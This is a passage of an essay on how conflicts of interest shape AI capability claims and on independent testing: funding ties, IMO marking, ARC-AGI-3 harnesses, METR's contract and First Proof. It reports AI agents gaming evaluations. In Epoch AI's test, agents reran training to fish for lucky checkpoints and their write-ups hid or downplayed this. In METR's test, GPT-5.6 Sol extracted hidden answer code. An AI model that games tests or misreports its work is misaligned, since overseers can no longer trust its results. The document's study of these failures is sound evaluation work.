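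*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from leading AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers were more influential and more insular in what they cited. Experts with no company ties may therefore get much of their information from company-funded research, which would make their agreement with company researchers less independent than it looks. The finding isn't evidence that the industry-funded papers were wrong.

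Undeclared ties also occur in work addressed to governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

A benchmark can have an undeclared sponsor too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Anyone relying on the score therefore had to trust the company advertising it, though none of this shows that the score was inflated.

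### Whether industry experts are more bullish

LEAP's first three surveys showed no pattern of people in the AI industry expecting faster progress than academics do. Such a pattern should appear if financial interest shaped opinions in a simple way. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy specialists with one another, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the same people answered many questions, so the comparisons were not independent.

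This is good evidence against a large gap between professions, but we can learn little from it about the companies that make the boldest claims. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had been more bullish than each of the other 56, the industry median would have risen only to about the 68th percentile of those 56. Opinions in LEAP vary so much that a statistical test could miss a shift of that size.

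The leaders of AI companies were much more bullish than the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute collected their public predictions.

| Leader | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
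| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI may arrive in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030. The panel's later forecasts also put AGI decades after the leaders' dates.

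The leaders' jobs may explain part of the contrast. A chief executive can attract investors, customers and staff better with a specific date than with a probability distribution. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites a suggestion in *The Economist* that marketing may be part of the motive for the boldest claims. An engineer answering a survey has much less reason to impress anyone, even if she owns shares in the same company.

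People's beliefs can also affect which jobs they take. Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI was a century away would have been unlikely to found a company to build it, so a laboratory's leaders might expect AGI unusually soon even if they had no money at stake. Reporters also probably repeat the more striking predictions. Hassabis had a similar financial interest to Musk's but gave a much later date, which suggests that financial interest alone doesn't determine what leaders say.

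Leaders may also have known more than the panel. LEAP's experts were too pessimistic about the Millennium Prize Problems and a hard programming benchmark, and people who had seen unreleased models might have predicted these more accurately. But inside knowledge does not explain every bold prediction. Musk's prediction was for the end of 2025, and in October of that year GPT-5 still failed Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory. The deadline for Amodei's prediction is still a year away.

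People sometimes forecast against their own interest. In a later LEAP survey, superforecasters were reportedly the group most optimistic about AI's ability to forecast, which would make their own skill less valuable. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the Institute's benchmark for top human forecasters by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary gave a very different impression from the full report.

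### Why a company might understate what its AI can do

A company that admits its model could help someone make a biological weapon may have to pay for safeguards, delay the release or accept new regulation. It therefore has a reason to find that the model falls just short of that capability. It could easily do so without lying, because a model usually scores lower if testers give it less time or fewer tools. The choice of harness alone can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A company could advertise the higher score to customers and use the lower one to reassure a regulator.

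Companies may also want to hide a lead from competitors, avoid alarming workers about their jobs, or keep expectations low before the next release. A contract can create a similar motive, as OpenAI's former AGI clause did for Microsoft. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares the technology industry with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was still too weak. That strategy works better if a company's own safety tests are inconclusive.

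Company reports make it hard to tell how often this happens. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that AI developers differed considerably in how they reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. There is good reason to omit some details, since publishing a dangerous question and the model's answer could help an attacker. But the same secrecy would also hide half-hearted testing.

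OpenAI raised its risk ratings in 2025, which is some evidence against systematic understatement, though a high rating also benefits the company by advertising a powerful model. Outsiders are at least somewhat better placed to notice understatement on safety tests than overstatement about agents. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, developers were the only source of results for 15% of pairings of a model with an agent benchmark, but for under 1% of pairings with a safety benchmark.

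### The case for listening to insiders

Insiders see AI systems months before anyone else, which matters a great deal when the systems improve as fast as they have in 2026. When someone who has watched an unreleased model solve a problem says that AI will soon solve it, she is reporting what she saw more than forecasting. Outsiders who dismiss her because she owns shares may be ignoring the best evidence available.

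Insiders also know about failures that never appear in demonstrations, such as unsuccessful training runs and tasks on which the model gets stuck, so their enthusiasm may already account for objections that outsiders think they have missed. No outsider could have supplied DeepMind's report that its own progress had not sped up or OpenAI's figures on how often its agents need help.

Their defenders add that a false claim damages an expert's credibility. This argument is most persuasive for claims that others can check quickly, such as the one Kevin Weil made about the Erdős problems and soon deleted. It is less persuasive for AGI, because a speaker can always switch to another definition. When Jensen Huang declared AGI for the second time in a year, he still made headlines.

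### Telling bias from better information

An insider can be biased but better informed than an outsider. Suppose company researchers forecast benchmark scores that are five points too high on average, with a standard deviation of five points. Outsiders have no bias, but their errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, for the insiders and 12 for the outsiders. A reader would do better to use the insiders' forecasts, preferably after subtracting five points from them.

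To estimate that correction, researchers would need insiders and outsiders to answer the same questions before the results were known. The questions would have to cover areas where AI fell short of expectations as well as areas where it exceeded them, because optimists look unbiased whenever progress is fast. LEAP could do some of this as its questions resolve, if it recruited enough employees of the leading companies to report that group's accuracy separately. Comparing those employees' confidential forecasts with their employers' public ones would also show how much of the optimism is publicity.

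To study verdicts on existing models, researchers could copy Oostrom's method and have the developer, a rival and an independent laboratory run the same test on the same model. They would also need a list of every version and benchmark the developer tried, because unpublished trials explained most of the bias in medicine. For dangerous capabilities, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* recommends that developers say beforehand which results would indicate a substantial rise in risk, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome score.

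Bosten and Kleinberg suggest studying how researchers' publications change when they join industry. Studying forecasts in the same way would help separate the effect of financial interest from that of inside information. If a researcher began to predict faster AI progress after accepting a job and a grant of shares, but before seeing any unreleased model, inside information could not explain the change. If her forecast changed only after she used the model, giving outsiders the same access would show whether their forecasts changed too.

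## Independent testing and outside judges

If a company's interests can affect how it tests its own system, an obvious remedy is to have someone else test it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticising the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But an outside test may be only partly independent, because the company may still control the funding, the tasks, how the system is run, how the answers are marked or what is published.

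An evaluator who depends on the company's money may go easy on it to get more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the energy company Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A company that has seen the tasks can train its model on them, and graders it has chosen may favor the model in doubtful cases. If the company can block publication, the public may see only the flattering results.

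A company that runs the system itself can make many attempts and submit the best one. Suppose a system solves a problem on 20% of attempts. In ten attempts, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving the problem at least once. If the company can recognise a correct answer, it can submit only that one, and even an impartial marker will not see the failed attempts.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

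In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The two companies' answers were marked by different people.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the system | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Who marked the answers | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
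| When the company announced | 19 July | 21 July, with the IMO's permission |
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |

OpenAI had not entered the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI's three markers worked independently and agreed unanimously on the scores, Analytics India Magazine reported. Google had arranged for official marking, and IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed its score.

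In an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, Thang Luong, who led Google's project, stressed that the IMO's organisers have their own grading guideline. A guideline matters most for incomplete proofs, because it sets how many points a partial argument earns. Both companies claimed full marks on five problems and no marks on the sixth. Any competent marker should give full marks to a complete and correct proof. OpenAI's choice of markers is therefore a smaller weakness than it would be for a history essay, though a friendly marker could still overlook a gap.

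One of the people who marked the students' papers that year thought that even "officially graded" was a misrepresentation at best. In a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), the grader argues that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from using a process that all the IMO's officials have endorsed. The post describes employees of one AI company bringing laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot, a poor setting for careful work. The post doesn't name a company, and Dolinar's statement is good evidence for Google's score.

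The companies also argued about timing. Demis Hassabis said Google had waited because the IMO's board had asked AI companies to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had been celebrated. According to Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company had spoken to a board member before announcing. The order of the announcements meant that OpenAI's score made headlines without any official check, but it didn't affect whether the proofs were correct.

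Outsiders learned little from either procedure about how the companies had produced the answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, acknowledge that the IMO's review did not cover Google's "system, processes, or underlying model". They also disclose that Google gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model was not built for the IMO and had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet.

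These conditions matter more than the choice of markers for judging how general the systems were, but the only evidence for them was the companies' own statements. The grader who wrote *IMO 2025* wanted someone outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

### The perfect scores of 2026

The IMO's organisers seem to have had more control the following year. AI companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers within a time limit, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 students achieved one.

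Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organisers had marked its answers. The Standard didn't report who marked Huawei's answers and quoted no confirmation from the IMO for either company. Xiaohongshu therefore claims a stronger procedure than OpenAI used in 2025, but there was better public evidence for Google's score that year, because the IMO's president vouched for it by name.

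Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four. His firm has invested in Anthropic, so he isn't entirely disinterested, and The Standard doesn't say who did the marking. But Das was not testing his own product, and three of the four models came from companies other than Anthropic. If outsiders can get perfect scores from several companies' models, we no longer have to rely on whoever marked Xiaohongshu's paper to know whether AI can solve such problems.

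### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize had much more control over its test of GPT-6 Astra than the IMO did over either company's system in 2025. It wrote the games, ran the model and published the results. To win a game in ARC-AGI-3, a player has to try things out, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a series of moves. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses.

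| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which limits every company's model to its own notes, so this is the score to use when comparing Astra with a rival. With the adapter, which let it use the memory features OpenAI designed for it, Astra scored 99.9%. That score matters more to a business that plans to use those features.

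The adapter scores barely depended on the reasoning setting. The best of the six was 99.9%, but a typical score was nearer 98%. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter made Astra about 3.7 times faster and roughly halved the amount of text it processed. In the standard harness, Astra may have been spending much of its effort re-deriving things it had already worked out.

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness, and many reports compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Of the apparent gain of 92 percentage points, 55 came from replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness and 37 from giving Astra the adapter. Without a score for Sol with the adapter, nobody can say how much better Astra is when both models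 use it. Sol might have improved a great deal, since a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

But The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role. A harness can't solve a game without a model, and Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness.

ARC Prize's published table was also useful because the figures in OpenAI's announcement kept changing. According to The Next Web, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the live announcement gave 99.99%. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five other figures after publication, including Astra's rate of false statements on one test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Most of the changes favoured Astra, but some raised Anthropic's scores. A researcher at another company told Fortune that results often shift in the last hours before a launch,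 and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a figure. ARC Prize was not perfectly consistent either, since François Chollet gave the standard score as 66% in a post.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the system AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it pointed out that the real world is more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize has some interest in there being more to test, since it makes tests and is already planning its next benchmark. But it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not adopt this position in response to Astra's result.

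Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Some models remained far behind, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.55% in November despite scoring 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

The results table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model but not the harness that produced it. The scores for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) and GPT-6 (99.95%) must come from different harnesses, because GPT-6 Astra never scored above 62.7% in the standard one. Comparing them repeats The Next Web's mistake. The missing harness information also makes it hard to know how much of the gap between Inkling and the leaders comes from the models themselves.

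### Epoch AI's research test

A game has a solution that its designer already knows, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that AI can discover something new. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test that came closer to original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how AI agents were asked to invent a better way to train a model, and compares their results with a method that human researchers had recently published. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human researchers' paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips.

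On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents' own write-ups gave a much better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods at length without making clear that those methods did little or already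 existed.

Epoch AI therefore had to check every result by hand. Companies that measure how much research their agents do could be misled, since a count of finished projects could include many like these. The agents' write-ups were also misleading in much the same way as a company's selective launch announcement, though Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the agents were deliberately cheating or confused.

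Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but its write-up didn't mention this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still difficult for AI even when it doesn't have to think of the idea.

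This early version of the test had only one research problem, so its results are not general measures of research ability. It also used a published success as the comparison. Human researchers try many ideas that fail and never write them up, and a typical researcher with the same computing budget might also have found nothing. A fairer comparison would give several people the same task and the same 3,000 hours.

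Epoch AI has also tried AI on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capability, met the standard it expects of its employees. Epoch AI supplied both the tasks and the standard, so the result shows how useful the models are to one research group, which may be demanding.

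### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI had a conflict of interest of its own when it created FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI secretly funded. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI paid for 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems, and Epoch AI could not share them with anyone else without written permission. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

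The contract left Epoch AI free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. Epoch could also have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and it admits that it should have done so more systematically.

The main worry was that OpenAI had the solutions and had promised only verbally not to train on them. The blog post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. In the discussion of the post, one reader urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without testing the model on new problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

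Epoch AI therefore prepared a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and receive the questions, but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on this set than on the other problems, that would suggest it had memorised answers.

A set of 50 held-out problems can detect only a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6 percentage points, so a score anywhere from 13% to 37% would be unsurprising. A five-point gain from seeing the solutions would probably go undetected. A company could also hire mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, although there is no evidence that OpenAI did.

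Disclosure has improved since then. Our World in Data now states alongside the FrontierMath scores it publishes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Readers can see whose scores to examine most carefully, although the disclosure won't correct an inflated score.

### Paying for access with independence

Outsiders need an AI company's cooperation to test anything it hasn't released. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in late 2025 had only the same access as ordinary customers. A few had more, usually under confidential contracts that let the company influence what they tested and published.

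When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it read the model's full reasoning, which ARC Prize could not do with Astra. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR (2026) says that the review was meant only to protect confidential information and changed none of the conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same condition for its 2025 report on GPT-5, then the only report on its website that had needed such approval.

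METR's openness about the condition is a good reason to trust this report. But if a company blocked a report, the public might never find out it existed. A reader who sees ten favourable evaluations under such contracts can't tell whether companies blocked any unfavourable ones.

Even with this access, METR could not reliably estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that Sol could complete half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

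| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its judgement was only partly independent of the company's own testing.

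Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Their proposals are mainly about safety and security, but the same rules would help with claims about capability. Several coauthors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They disclose their employers, and the problems they describe match what METR says about its own contract.

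Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for evaluators. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the first members together. Evaluators paid this way would be less afraid of losing a particular client, but they might still avoid offending the industry as a whole, especially if the companies chose who ran the fund.

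### Government review

Governments can pay for tests themselves, and some can require companies to cooperate. So far, these powers have given them little influence over companies' claims. When Brockman introduced Astra as the start of the AGI era, he told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and explicitly not a clearance for release. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

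A model can therefore complete the American review without anyone certifying that it is safe, let alone that it is AGI. The European rules might help outsiders check a claim about a released product, but not a claim about an internal model, such as the one OpenAI credited with its Navier–Stokes solution.

Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. But the researchers doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and would rather have private auditors do most of the work under public supervision. They also argue that this arrangement would stop any one institution from having too much power over AI.

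Governments can also have a stake in the results of AI tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, develops shared methods of testing AI. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists supporting "confident adoption" of the technology as one of its aims. An official who wants businesses to adopt AI has some reason to prefer reassuring results, and one who wants a national company to attract investors may prefer impressive ones.

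Publishing the methods would make such preferences easier to detect, but evaluators can't publish everything. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or let developers train on the test.

### Recording disagreement

Outside judges can assess the evidence without giving a single verdict. The expert panel in OpenAI's former contract with Microsoft would have had to decide whether AGI had arrived, because money depended on the answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026 summarised the evidence on advanced AI for governments without having to make such a decision, and it made no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international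 organisations.

Because the contributors don't have to agree on a conclusion, they can say where they differ. The first edition, in January 2025, stated that experts disagreed about whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. A panel that had to choose one of these would have left out that disagreement or presented a united front, as geneticists did in 1956.

The same approach would suit a system like Astra. Experts could agree on its score with each harness and agree that the games are simpler than most real work. They could separately record that some of them think an AGI must succeed with only its own notes, while others would let it use whatever memory its developer provides. Readers could then apply the standard they care about without guessing what a majority meant by "AGI".

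A report of this kind can make a question look more open than it is if it gives three dissenters as much space as 97 people who agree. It could reduce that risk by stating how many experts hold each view and what evidence would change their minds. Such a report is also of little use to a court or regulator that needs a yes or no by a certain date. Reports on AI also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, for example, appeared in February, seven months before Astra.

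## Tests fixed in advance: registered problems, wagers and checked proofs

Once they have seen the results, even impartial judges can argue about which test should count or how high the pass mark should be. Pre-registration prevents this by requiring organisers to publish the test, the pass mark and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose a new model is no better than its rival but has a 10% chance of beating it by an impressive margin on any one benchmark through luck. A company that tries 20 unrelated benchmarks has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one impressive win to announce. If it had to name a single benchmark beforehand, the chance would be 10%. Registering the number of attempts as well would stop the company from reporting only its best run.

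Registering a poor test in advance doesn't make it a good one. If Hofstadter had registered his guess that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, he would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent. A company could also register ten tests and publish only the one it passed, so anyone who registers a test should have to publish the result even if it is a failure.

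### First Proof

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., February 2026), eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own research. They had answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet and out of talks, so no model could have learned them in training. They posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February. This made it hard for them to change the answers after seeing what AI produced.

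The organisers were less strict about everything else. They set no marking scheme and invited anyone to try the questions, asking participants to share a complete transcript if possible. They said the questions were not yet a benchmark.

OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts at midnight on 14 February, just as the secrecy was due to end. It thought at least six were probably correct. According to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered that to at least five within a week because the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced it that its answer to the second question was wrong.

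Even those five are hard to interpret because people helped the model. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after hearing from experts, and for some questions chose the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, which introduces an essay by Tamara Kolda, one of the organisers, objects that this was strictly against the project's rules. OpenAI had admitted that its process fell short of a controlled evaluation. But the organisers had not enforced any rules, so the main lesson of the dispute is that someone other than the entrant should run the test.

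According to Harvard FAS, the organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check. For the next round, they set up a non-profit foundation, ran every system themselves and turned down offers to test companies' internal models. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that about 30 specialists marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust another mathematician to fix it without checking the repair.

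| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Who marked the answers | Mathematicians, informally online | About 30 referees, blind | About 30 referees, blind |
| OpenAI's model alone | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's estimate | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Best system | No official ranking | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The best system in both later rounds was ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team built to call several companies' models. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. But the published June decisions show ProofCouncil passing six problems. First Proof seems to have credited it with a seventh, which it never answered because of errors in OpenAI's service. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the June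 score as "six or seven".

A rise from five to seven out of ten could easily be luck, and the October problems were different, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. The scores also don't show what share of ordinary research problems AI can solve. Before the June test, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten problems they kept.

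The people who contributed problems in June also wrote down beforehand how hard and how novel they thought their own solutions were. Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, contributed a variant of it and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof, and two didn't cite it. Schwartz had stated his standard in advance, so nobody could accuse him of raising it afterwards. On a different problem, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved slightly more than the human solution.

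Wrong proofs can waste a lot of an expert's time. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for essentially the theorem it had been asked to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. The October round therefore deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. Anthropic's entry left some blank. Referees scored citation quality separately and found it adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

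First Proof took no funding for its first round, but for the later ones it accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it was testing. It publishes the referees' reports, the AI systems' answers and the logs, so outsiders can at least look for favouritism.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Referees are scarce, and 30 of them can mark only a few dozen answers in a round. Mathematicians can avoid this limit by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system states a theorem and writes its proof in Lean, and the software checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof with a gap does not compile, so no expert has to judge whether the proof is valid.

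*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used Lean to test AI on 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the problems. Five AI systems each got $300 per problem and the same published harness, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none.

That is a modest score for a system that many people were calling AGI a few weeks later, but the number of failures is known. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". In the same month, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, each found for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

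OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. For most of the rest of the 372, the model solved only special cases. Solving hundreds of open problems is a major achievement, but someone who saw only the manuscripts might guess that the model solves most of what it attempts.

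OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean catches this kind of error, so the withdrawals give little reason to doubt the manuscripts whose main results Lean had checked.

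About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but some of that code doesn't cover the main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, looked at 290 results with code and found that in around 38 the code didn't state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who learned only that the manuscript had been "checked in Lean" would probably assume that it did.

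Someone must also check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it would compile. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem is accidentally about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist.

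How much people must check depends on the statement being proved. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition that Lean's users already trust, so an expert can read it in minutes. The AI company Axiom later announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

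Outsiders may need a company's help even to run the proof checker. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to examine the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a much larger machine that Anthropic provided.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem matters. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions of the October release. Tim Santens had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called two unrelated solutions "deeply creative" and recognised a favourite trick of his own in both. Leech and colleagues were less sure how original the zeta function proof was, because the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but they agreed that the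 result was of the highest importance. A proof's validity doesn't establish its originality, so people who want to know whether AI has become a creative mathematician still have to rely on experts.

### Three wagers

Most milestones can't be stated in Lean, but people who disagree about them can still agree on a test by betting on it.

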